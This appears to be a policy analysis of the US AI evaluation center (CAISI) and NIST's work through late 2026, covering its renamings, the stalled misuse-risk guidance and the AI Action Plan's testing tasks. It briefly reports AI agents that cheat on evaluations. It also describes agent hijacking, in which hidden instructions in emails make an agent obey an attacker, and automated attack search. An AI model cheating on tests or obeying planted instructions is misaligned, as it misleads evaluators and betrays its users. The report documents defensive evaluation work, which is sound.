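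Loss of control is the more interesting omission from Commerce's list. Commerce did ask for tests of "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. American models can also behave covertly, and detecting this is much the same technical problem. The center's staff haven't kept strictly to the list. Its research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a problem that can arise with models from any country.

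### Staff, leadership and budget

For a while in early 2025, it was unclear whether the AI institute would survive. News reports in February said that NIST was about to lose 497 jobs, some of them in its semiconductor programs, and that the cuts would gut the institute. Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered Fortune's questions when it published its story. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the magazine that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

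Lutnick kept the institute, so the worst of these fears didn't come true, but its parent agency, NIST, had a good deal of turnover at the top. A week after his announcement, NIST's acting director, Craig Burkhardt, briefed the agency's outside advisory committee. Six of the seven people on his slide of leadership changes were serving in an acting capacity, including the chief financial officer and the head of the Standards Coordination Office (NIST, 2025).

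The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

Fall had no permanent replacement by November 8, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that had stopped publishing its research and whose staff were reporting to the White House. The arrangement raised concerns about the center's independence. If the testers answer to the president's staff, a company that gets a bad result, or its government if the company is foreign, can more easily dismiss the result as political.

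The center soon returned to issuing guidance. On November 24 it asked for public comment on a new draft about uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It was thus advising other evaluators while reportedly no longer publishing its own findings, which is awkward because readers of such advice would like to see how the center applies it.

There is little evidence about the center's funding. When Lutnick announced the conversion in 2025, Trump's outline budget for the coming year proposed maintaining funding for AI research, as MacKenzie noted in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The proposal covered AI research in general and gave no figure for the center, and Congress decides what to spend.

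### From "AI" to "SI"

The "SI" in the title of the November draft stands for Super Intelligence. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, when he said at the launch of his AI Action Plan that he couldn't stand it. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* that Trump tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025 and ran an online poll on new names on September 19, 2026. Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would use "super" from then on.

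He made this official on September 29 with Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must use the new term as far as the law permits, and as a matter of policy they "will not acknowledge" the old one.

The law firm Wiley described the order's legal effects in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The new term applies to letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that isn't law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, as do documents agencies have already issued. Under the order, SI covers what Congress defined as artificial intelligence in 2020: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives people have set.

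The order's use of "Super Intelligence" is confusing because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Under the order, even an ordinary spam filter counts as Super Intelligence, since it predicts which messages are junk. In NIST's recent drafts, "SI system" means the same thing as "AI system".

By the next day, NIST had retitled its main page on the subject, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. The page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, so evaluators have to search for NIST's guidance under two terms. Wiley also warned that federal usage might diverge from international industry standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programs, all of which refer to AI. That would be especially inconvenient for a center whose job includes shaping international standards.

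So far only the word has changed, but a new legal definition could change more. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That put the deadline at November 28. Congress would have to pass any new definition, and Wiley expects the proposals to include changes to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, the legal basis for much of NIST's AI work. If Congress defined SI as only the most capable systems, for instance, NIST could lose part of its mandate to develop tests for everyday systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

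### The center's name and tasks in late 2026

The center has been renamed, and its current NIST home page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, in the same order. "AI" has been changed to "SI" throughout. The center is still meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", with the same three examples, and to guard against foreign regulation.

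Apart from the new terms, the six tasks have only two small changes. In 2025 Commerce named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner in helping industry with voluntary standards and in the work on international standards. The page now has "NIST staff" in both places. The laboratory is responsible for the AI Risk Management Framework, so this could be a step away from that older and broader approach to risk. It could equally be a simplification of the wording, since the laboratory's people are NIST staff.

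The second renaming, in 2026, was a much smaller change than the first because it left the center's purpose the same. In June 2025 Lutnick had changed both the name and the purpose. The list doesn't cover all of the center's work, since NIST hasn't added the specific evaluation jobs that the Action Plan gave the center in July 2025.

### Whether the core mission survived

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the 2025 conversion as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He pointed to the center's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation, and risks from domestic and foreign models. He also wanted lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority, so he had a reason to describe it as bipartisan. The trade magazine CDO Magazine similarly reported in *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center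 for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) that the center would continue evaluating the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

Carvao agreed that the administration had confirmed its commitment to standards, but thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". This view is compatible with Carson's if the core mission was to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, a job the center kept. The two views are less compatible if the mission also included checking how AI affects its users or whether a model stays under its developer's control, because Lutnick's list omits the first and mentions something like the second only for foreign systems.

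The consortium's new name is a later test of the two readings. On May 29, 2026, NIST announced that the AI Safety Consortium had become the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) quoted the agency's reason as "to reflect the group's newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. NIST also said the change would help carry out Trump's Action Plan. FedScoop noted that the plan called for the consortium to work on measurement that would "promote the development of AI", and saw this as part of a continuing "trend away from safety".

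The name and stated goals support FedScoop's account, but the program of work is harder to reconcile with it. NIST divided the consortium into six task groups, on testing and evaluation, risks and impacts, the science of measurement, documentation, chemical and biological security, and the bias and limitations of generative tools. At least three of those would have suited the old institute. The inclusion of bias is surprising given the events of March 2025, although NIST could mean political slant, discrimination or both.

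Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. In its notice to prospective members, NIST also said it was "restarting" the chemical and biological group from the consortium's earlier form. So the consortium's work had stopped for a time even in biosecurity, which Lutnick had named as a priority.

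## The US draft guidance on managing misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1)

The US center's most detailed guidance on biological, chemical and cyber risks, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also stalled in early 2025. The center released the second draft on January 15, five days before Trump took office, and accepted comments until March 15, but it has not published a final version.

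The voluntary guidelines are mainly for companies that develop dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, not accidents. This includes misuse involving weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children and of real people who haven't consented. NIST asks developers to consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what a malicious person could already do with existing tools.

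### From a planned model to a release decision

NIST sets seven objectives for developers: identify the risk, plan for it, protect the model from intruders, measure the risk, reduce it before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how they do all this. Each objective has several practices, each with examples of records that would show whether a developer had followed it.

Suppose a company is planning a language model that it expects to be good at finding flaws in software. Before training starts, it studies proxy models, which are models already in use with similar abilities, for evidence of how people have misused them and how well their safeguards have worked. It then forecasts what its own model will be able to do and writes threat profiles. One profile might describe a criminal gang that extorts money from hospitals, the steps in its attacks, the steps the model could help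 with, and the resulting harm. The company estimates how likely and how serious each harm is. It records all of this, along with its reasons for thinking that the profiles cover enough of the possible threats. Where possible, it also compares its past predictions about proxy models with what happened.

In an appendix on cyber misuse, NIST shows how a developer might estimate the added risk. If a model automates work that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80% as long, and the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks now cost their victims $1 billion a year, the model adds $250 million to annual losses. NIST warns that the true figure could be lower, because the extra targets may be harder to break into, or higher, because quicker attacks may attract more criminals. A model could also make each attack more likely to succeed. There was no consensus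 yet on how to model these effects.

The company next decides which safeguards each expected ability requires and explains why they should be enough. It also writes down what it will do if later tests show they aren't. The company can be honest about this more easily before training than after, when it has spent the money and wants to release the model.

If theft of the model would add to the risk, the company should assess its security, including against dishonest employees, and keep a summary of the evidence. If the company learns that the danger of theft has increased, NIST recommends adjusting or halting development until the problem is under control.

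For the fourth objective, the company measures what the model can do during training, after training and again inside a finished product. It can start with cheap automated tests and may be able to stop there if the model fails easy tasks, because it probably can't do much harder ones. Otherwise it moves on to more realistic tests, such as having the model break into a simulated network. Evaluators should elicit the model's full ability, allow for attackers who might try harder, and check for overlap between the test and the training data. They should describe each test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it.

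Many cyber benchmarks use puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text. NIST considers these benchmarks useful for comparing models with each other or with human experts. They are less informative about real attacks, because the puzzles are smaller and simpler than real software and their designers make sure they have a solution.

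NIST AI 800-1 also recommends that the company have a red team attack its safeguards. The team should have a clear goal, an incentive to reach it, and at least as much information as an attacker would have. If it has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the company can compensate by giving it more access or breaking the task into easier parts. The company should record who was on the team, what resources they had and how far they got.

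The company then estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If this is too high, it can add safeguards, test for longer or limit the release. For instance, it could give verified defenders first access to a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities, so they can fix flaws before attackers find them. NIST warns that organizations are slow to install fixes and that many old systems can't be fixed at all. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning how to get more out of the model. The company records why it judged the risk acceptable.

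Under the draft guidance, a company monitors for misuse after release, prepares its response and pays outsiders who report weaknesses. It promises in writing that it won't sue researchers who test the model in good faith or restrict their accounts. It also publishes regular reports on its tests and safeguards, and shares verified cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases. It can withhold details that would help an attacker, or share them only with the government.

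As with the UK institute's safeguard principles, published three weeks later, the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

### How chemistry and biology differ

A company whose model is good at chemistry would work toward the same seven objectives, but it couldn't test the model as directly. An evaluator can let a model attack a copy of a real network, but can't safely let it help someone make a chemical weapon. NIST recommends safe substitutes, such as producing a harmless agent that poses similar technical problems, or testing single steps of a longer process. Easy question sets are often of limited use because, as NIST noted, the best models already matched human experts on many of them.

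NIST considers uplift studies more reliable than expert opinion because they measure what people can do with a model's help. A study needs enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, and their expertise should match that of the attacker in the threat profile. Evaluators should also look closely at the best performers, whose results may be the most worrying. If a model makes two people out of 50 far more capable and does nothing for the rest, the average will hardly change.

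An attacker needs materials, equipment and a motive as well as help from a model. A model can help more with technical knowledge than with physical facilities, so a high score on a laboratory task doesn't show that an attack would succeed. Companies know little about who might attempt an attack, and NIST expected government agencies to supply threat profiles and information about likely attackers.

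NIST suggests stricter access as the balance between benefit and harm gets worse. A company might require a basic identity check for help with planning experiments, and proof that the user belongs to a research institution for help with laboratory work. It might very tightly restrict help with turning an agent into a weapon, which has almost no legitimate use.

### What changed from the first draft

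According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). That draft mentioned weapons and cyberattacks but had no separate guidance on either. The second draft adds two appendices on these subjects, which take up nearly half of its 58 pages, and a third on ways of measuring misuse risk.

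These additions gave evaluators much more to work with. In the main text, though, NIST mostly gave developers more freedom:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each threat profile | Match safeguards to abilities, considering the organization's risk tolerance |
| Release that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
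| Model that safeguards can't make safe | Possibly don't develop it | Possibly delay its development |
| Red teams | Use independent outside experts | Treat independence as one factor in choosing a team |
| Who receives detailed information | Independent people who can expose failings publicly | Other developers, deployers and others in the supply chain |

The loss of the threshold matters most, because a company that hasn't set a limit in advance can look at the results first and then decide that they are tolerable. There was a reasonable case for the change, however, since a precise limit means little if nobody can measure the risk precisely. The software trade group SIIA had asked NIST to acknowledge the limits of current measurement and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. NIST didn't adopt the label, but it added a note that some objectives may be hard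 to achieve fully with current science.

SIIA also complained that the first draft treated dual-use models as all alike. NIST said it had revised the guidelines to make them more useful to developers of open models. In 2024 it had advised developers to consider when publishing a model's weights was appropriate, since they can't take the weights back. In 2025 it repeated that warning but presented publication as a possible later stage, after the developer has offered the model through its own servers and seen how people use it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes openness in AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

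The greater emphasis on marginal risk also helps developers of open models. If people can already download a similar model, publishing another one adds little risk. But each release raises the baseline, so ten developers could each add a little risk without any of them finding that its own model had made much difference.

### What became of the draft

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a final version, a withdrawal or a direct successor. The center's news page on NIST's website, which runs up to the uplift draft of November 2026, lists the misuse guidance only as the January 2025 draft. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's old guidelines page has no withdrawal notice.

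The guidance therefore counts as paused, but the only evidence is nearly 21 months of silence. No official appears to have announced a pause, and NIST could still publish a final version. It has meanwhile published later documents in the same series, on benchmark tests, statistics and monitoring.

Some newer work overlaps with the draft. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers harm from misuse, attacks on AI systems, and malfunctions, which is close to the draft's sixth objective. But it mainly collects participants' views, and NIST lists new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as future work. The November draft on uplift studies addresses part of the fourth objective. The advice on matching safeguards to risk and deciding whether to release a model has no obvious successor.

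NIST hasn't given a reason, so any explanation rests on circumstantial evidence. The draft may have lost its legal basis, and become awkward to finish, when Trump revoked Biden's order. NIST had tied the draft to that order in its official notice, as copied by FR Tracker, and had taken its definition of a dual-use foundation model from it. But NIST also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which is still in force, and Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum. The revocation didn't stop the work immediately either. On February 4, two weeks later, NIST updated its announcement of the draft and left the invitation to comment in place.

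A staff shortage is another plausible reason for the delay. News of possible job cuts at NIST came while the comment period was open, and revising the long appendices would have required specialists. A shortage could explain a short delay, but it is less convincing for one of 21 months, because the center tested several Chinese models and wrote other guidance in that time.

Changed priorities fit the evidence best, though the draft's subject remained a priority. Its two longest appendices cover the risks that Lutnick told the center to concentrate on in June 2025. Its advice on managing those risks fits his plans less well. He had promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, while the draft recommends that companies consider delaying a release and even halting development. It also suggests that companies align their public reports with the voluntary commitments that AI developers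 had made to Biden's White House. NIST could easily have removed that reference, but the advice on delaying and halting would have been harder to cut because the document's purpose was to manage the risk.

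## The evaluation tasks in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick gave the US center its new name and tasks, the White House gave it more tasks in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Trump had told his advisers in January to write the plan. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Most of the plan is about other subjects, such as power lines, chip exports and job training, but one section covers building an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and another covers national security risks in frontier models. Other sections also include testing tasks.

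The proposals aren't numbered, so counts differ. In March 2026, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that there were more than 90, over 25 of which named NIST directly. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST said in December 2025 that the center alone had seventeen specific tasks.

### What a "recommended policy action" is

Legally, the plan's proposals were recommendations, and the White House listed each one under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". In Executive Order 14179, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Trump ordered his advisers to "develop and submit to the President an action plan", but he didn't order agencies to carry it out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that the key proposals were "just that — proposals", and that they relied on tools the federal government already had. Bullock (2025) similarly wrote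 in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and on what agencies did.

Trump signed three such orders the same day, covering permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and what he called "woke AI" in the federal government. Only the last has much to do with evaluation. It tells agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A developer can satisfy the neutrality principle by releasing certain information about its model, such as evaluations, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

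Trump's plan sets no deadlines for its evaluation tasks and provides no money for them. Biden's 2023 order had given NIST tasks with deadlines.

Even so, an agency that answers to the president can't easily ignore the White House's recommendations. NIST keeps the phrase "recommended policy actions" on its page of mandates but lists the plan alongside executive orders. Elsewhere it is less careful, saying in a notice about its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) that the plan "tasked" it with several actions, and calling the work "mandated" in a press release about its consortium. Any task that was new in the plan was therefore a new requirement for NIST in practice, although it rested on weaker authority than an executive order and the White House could drop it without revoking anything.

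### The tasks and their outcomes

In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, checked the 103 recommendations it counted in the plan against public evidence as of August 27, 2026. It judged seven complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and couldn't verify the other 33. A recommendation counted as complete if an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as a document or a program, whether or not that output had achieved anything.

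The table lists the tasks that concern evaluation, broadly interpreted. "No public sign" means that neither the Wilson Center's article nor NIST's pages report a result. Some of those tasks belong to defense and intelligence agencies, which may have done the work in secret.

| Task | Responsible body | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and resources for federal agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including the US center | Partly done: general drafts, checklists promised |
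| Science of measuring and evaluating models | NIST, Department of Energy, National Science Foundation, other science agencies | Partly done: research continues |
| Meetings on building evaluations, at least twice a year | US center | Partly done at best: public webinars |
| Testbeds in secure, real-world settings | Department of Energy, National Science Foundation | Partly done: several funded |
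| NIST consortium | Commerce Department | Partly done: relaunched, no published results |
| Tests of frontier models for national security risks | US center, with developers and other agencies | Partly done: tests under way |
| Tests of adversaries' systems for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, with comparisons to US systems | US center, with national security agencies | Partly done: several evaluations published |
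| National security evaluations, built and kept up to date | US center, national security agencies, research institutions | Partly done: task force at work |
| Recruitment of leading AI researchers | NIST, US center, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | Partly done: recruitment drive in December 2025 |
| Research on Chinese models' censorship and party talking points | US center | Done: results published |
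| Removal of three subjects from the AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Partly done: revision under way, nothing published |
| Standards efforts in particular industries, including measures of productivity | NIST | Partly done: pilots and roundtables |
| Places where companies can try out AI tools and share results | Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, with NIST's support | No public sign |
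| A hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, control and security flaws | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, US center, National Science Foundation | No public sign |
| A virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems | Defense | No public sign |
| A guideline and benchmark for deepfake evidence, which NIST was to "consider" | NIST | Partly done: working group, test kit planned |
| An AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence, with Defense and the US center | No public sign |
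| AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams | NIST, including the US center | Partly done: workshop report, voluntary practices |
| AI in the government's cyber incident playbooks | No lead named; the playbooks belong to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | No public sign |

Every task that NIST or the center leads has produced something. The five tasks with no public sign of progress are all mainly the responsibility of other agencies or shared among several.

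In its March 2026 briefing, NIST matched its projects to the plan's tasks, but some of the matches are loose and give a generous account of its progress. For example, the White House wanted guidelines to help federal agencies test AI systems for their own missions and for compliance with existing law. For this task, NIST listed its draft on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, and two companion documents on statistics and monitoring. Agencies could use these, but on the same slide NIST gave its goal as guidelines for "frontier developers". A benefits office checking whether a chatbot explains its rules correctly has different problems from a company about to release a new model.

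The White House asked the center to bring agencies and researchers together twice a year to share what they had learned about building evaluations. NIST listed a weaker match for this task, a webinar series from a different part of the agency, the Information Technology Laboratory. More than 1,700 people registered for the March session, too many to do much sharing, and its topic was international standards. The April session, on building measurement into systems of AI agents, was closer to the subject.

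### Measurement science and testbeds

The research on measurement is more substantial, although it began before the plan. Part of it concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. To test for this, the center built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first experiments in January 2025, six months before the plan.

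The center has since built a system that looks for such attacks automatically. It uses evolutionary search, which generally means trying many attacks, keeping the ones that work best, varying them and trying again. The system then estimates how much effort it takes to break a given model. NIST noted that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. For instance, a model may resist all 500 attacks on a fixed list but fail against a slightly reworded version of one of them. The UK institute's safeguard work relies on a similar measure of attacker effort.

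NIST also counted its ARIA program and its generative AI challenge toward this task. Both date from 2024, so for this task the plan mostly gave existing work a new justification.

The Wilson Center found that the National Science Foundation had funded testbeds for agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems, among other fields. The center reported nothing comparable from the Department of Energy, which shares the task. NIST wasn't asked to build a testbed under this item, but in July 2026 it launched a program that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

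The White House also asked NIST to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in particular industries. By March 2026 NIST was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity. NIST and the White House science office were also inviting people in healthcare, finance and education to roundtables on what had kept them from adopting AI. NIST hoped to turn their answers into a list of evaluations for the center to carry out. This is an unusual way for a testing body to choose its tests, because the aim is to remove doubts that stop people from using AI. It could still produce useful tests. For example, if a hospital won't buy a note-taking system because nobody knows how often it invents symptoms, a test could measure that.

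### Testing models before agencies buy them

The General Services Administration (GSA) handles central purchasing for the federal government. After the plan came out, GSA launched USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models for free. On March 18, 2026, the center agreed to help GSA with testing, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

Under the agreement, the center supplies testing tools and advice on methods. It helps GSA choose benchmarks, interpret the scores, and run hands-on tests in the work that federal employees do. According to GSA, the two bodies also promised evaluation guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use. Some are for testing a system before an agency starts using it, and others are for measuring how well it performs afterwards.

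An agency that wants a model to summarize letters from the public would learn very little from a general reasoning benchmark. A better test would be to run the model on a few hundred old letters and have staff check each summary for omissions and inventions. The test would also include a few letters containing hidden instructions, to see whether the model followed them. The agency would then repeat the test after the supplier updated the model. Most agencies don't have staff who know how to set up such a test, so a decent checklist could help them a lot.

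This agreement comes closest to what the White House asked for in its task on federal agencies' own evaluations. But neither announcement makes a passing score a condition of purchase, and the agreement by itself doesn't require any agency to use the guidelines. NIST's list of AI news, which runs to late November 2026, includes the agreement but no resulting guidelines or checklists. The Wilson Center counted GSA's purchasing tools among the plan's clearest results, but also cited a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that four agencies, including GSA, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

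### The relaunched consortium

The White House asked the Commerce Department to convene NIST's consortium to develop new measurement science. The consortium's renaming in May 2026 carried out that recommendation ten months later. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that outsiders could not easily tell what the group had been doing until then, because NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

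NIST described the work of the six new task groups as follows:

- The group on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, NIST's collective term for checking AI systems) works on a "zero draft", an early version of a standard that NIST will hand to private standards bodies. It is meant to help people determine whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.
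- The annotation group supports a tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in the ARIA program.
- The group on evaluation methods collects gaps and open questions from across the field and ranks them.
- The documentation group writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and the tests done on them.
- The chemical and biological security group shares new approaches to measurement in those fields.
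- The group on bias and the limitations of generative AI, known as BENGAL, works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm.

BENGAL's description helps explain why a group on bias survived. BENGAL covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. "Bias" here seems to mean mainly whatever could mislead an analyst, rather than discrimination against job applicants. It's still odd that NIST has people working on misinformation while under instructions to delete the word from its risk framework.

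In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, dated July 2026, NIST said it expected the consortium's activity to "resume in earnest" in August. Any organization with relevant expertise can apply, including foreign ones, but individuals can't join on their own. An organization's agreement with NIST must name everyone who contributes, even informally.

Members may describe the consortium in public only with a fixed paragraph that NIST wrote, which includes a statement that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products through the consortium. They can share NIST's own announcements, but they must send a draft of any outside article to NIST for clearance. NIST has good reason to stop companies from advertising membership as a seal of approval, but these rules also make it hard for a member to say publicly that a task group has gone wrong. This matters more when the group publishes no records. By late November, NIST's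 news list had no results from any of the six groups.

### National security tests

In June 2025, Lutnick listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as risks. In the plan, the White House restored radiological and nuclear weapons to the list and added explosives. It reasoned that American models are the most capable, so foreign adversaries will soon have models that pose the same dangers. By this reasoning, the government should test American models even if it completely trusts the companies that make them.

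The center leads the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force, which carries out much of this work. As of March 2026, its other members were the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The members test models together and pass the findings to the security agencies that need them. The center's summary of its national security evaluations covered only cyber, chemical and biological abilities, but the Energy Department may well test for nuclear risks separately.

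More public evidence exists for CAISI's evaluations of foreign models. The Wilson Center cited CAISI's published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary joint assessment with the UK institute of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. It concluded that CAISI had "an operating evaluation function rather than a single report". NIST's news list supports this, with entries for the DeepSeek evaluation and for joint work with the UK institute. The separate task on Chinese censorship is the only one in the table that counts as done, because by March 2026 CAISI had published a report on how DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives.

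The Wilson Center couldn't find out how agencies use these findings when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. It suggested that the AI industry's own confusion about what benchmarks mean might be the reason. Secrecy is at least as likely, since the task force distributes its findings within the government, and outsiders can't tell whether a report went unused or was used in secret.

These tasks all depend on staff. In December 2025 NIST said it was looking for AI experts for the center through federal hiring, guest research posts and partnerships with nonprofits, and described the center as operating like a startup. Eleven months later ABC News called the center "tiny", and by then it had also lost its director, so recruitment has probably fallen well short of what the White House wanted.

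### Deepfake evidence and incidents

A lawyer can now challenge a genuine recording as a deepfake or submit a fake one as evidence. The White House asked NIST to consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, its existing program for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. NIST described two obstacles in its March briefing: American examiners had no standard guidelines or checklists, and few people trusted the existing detection tools because nobody had benchmarked them openly.

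A benchmark of known real and fake recordings would let an examiner tell a court how often a tool is wrong. NIST planned to form a working group of forensic specialists in early 2026, consult the Secret Service's experts, and release a first kit of tools, data and a benchmark system in September. The kit isn't on NIST's news list, so it is probably late. Bullock had singled out this part of the plan because courts might otherwise be unprepared for very convincing fakes.

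Work on incident response has moved faster, mostly since the Wilson Center finished its audit. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 and published the report in November. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that between those dates, NIST and CISA, working with the National Security Agency, issued ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. But NIST still lists an update to its general guidelines on cyber incidents as future work.

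### Removing three subjects from the risk framework

In the plan's section on free speech, the White House recommended that NIST remove three subjects from its AI Risk Management Framework: misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This is the only evaluation task in the plan that involves removing something.

Congress told NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it on January 26, 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts. The framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: "govern" (who is responsible and under what rules), "map" (what the system is for and what could go wrong), "measure" (how serious the risks are) and "manage" (what to do about them). It also defines a trustworthy system as one that is valid and reliable,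 safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. An evaluator can use that definition as a list of things to test.

How much NIST has to delete depends on how literally it takes the instruction. CSET noticed that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so there is no obvious text to remove for the first of the three deletions. The executive summary doesn't mention climate change by name either, although it lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm and defines sustainability. Nor does it contain the phrase "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", but it warns that without proper controls AI systems can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate" inequitable outcomes for individuals and communities.

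On a narrow reading, NIST could satisfy the White House by cutting a few phrases, and evaluators would hardly notice. On a broad reading, it would also have to cut the passages on equity and perhaps the whole idea of fairness as part of trustworthiness. A company using the list to check its hiring software would then not be prompted to compare how the software scores men and women. Discrimination law would still apply, but the company might not discover any bias until someone sued.

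More than 16 months after the plan, NIST hasn't published a revised framework. On its main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, and in a notice above the 1.0 text, NIST says a revision is under way. The notice also repeats the White House's instruction. NIST listed the revision under "Looking Ahead" in March 2026, but its news list through late November has no new version.

Deleting three subjects from a document shouldn't take more than a year, and NIST hasn't explained the delay. It may be planning a much larger rewrite, which would be reasonable for a framework it completed in early 2023, or it may be in no hurry to publish a version that critics will search for missing words. In the meantime, it continues to build on the old text. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a new companion on AI in critical infrastructure, and its 2024 companion on generative AI is still on the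 framework's page. The White House didn't mention the generative AI companion in its instruction, so it's unclear whether NIST will revise that too.

### Whether the plan widened or narrowed evaluation

The plan involved more government bodies in testing. Before 2025, the institute and NIST had done most of the work on evaluation methods. The White House wanted ordinary agencies to test the systems they use, regulators to consider evaluations when they apply existing law, and science agencies to fund testbeds. The plan also extended testing to subjects such as productivity and courtroom evidence, which had little to do with the institute's original purpose. Bullock, who works on AI law, welcomed most of this. He thought the science of evaluation was still at an early stage and that the plan included some promising ways to support it. He also argued that preparing for incidents makes the country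 more resilient without directly burdening innovation.

The argument that the plan narrowed evaluation is about which harms it covers. The White House asked for research on AI's effect on jobs, but it didn't ask anyone to test how models treat different groups of people or how they affect users' mental health or beliefs. It asked about political slant only in Chinese models and models the government buys. The plan addresses loss of control only indirectly. The White House admitted that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommended the hackathon and a research program on interpretability and control, led by the military's research agency. But the plan's list of national security risks to evaluate doesn't include a model escaping its developer's control.

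NIST's March 2026 briefing adds to that argument. The center's five focus areas were to spread AI through the US economy, help American AI abroad, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI and protect it from adversaries. Protecting the public from American AI wasn't one of them, though the briefing described tests of whether models could help someone build a weapon. The center was still running these tests but now explained them as a service to the industry.

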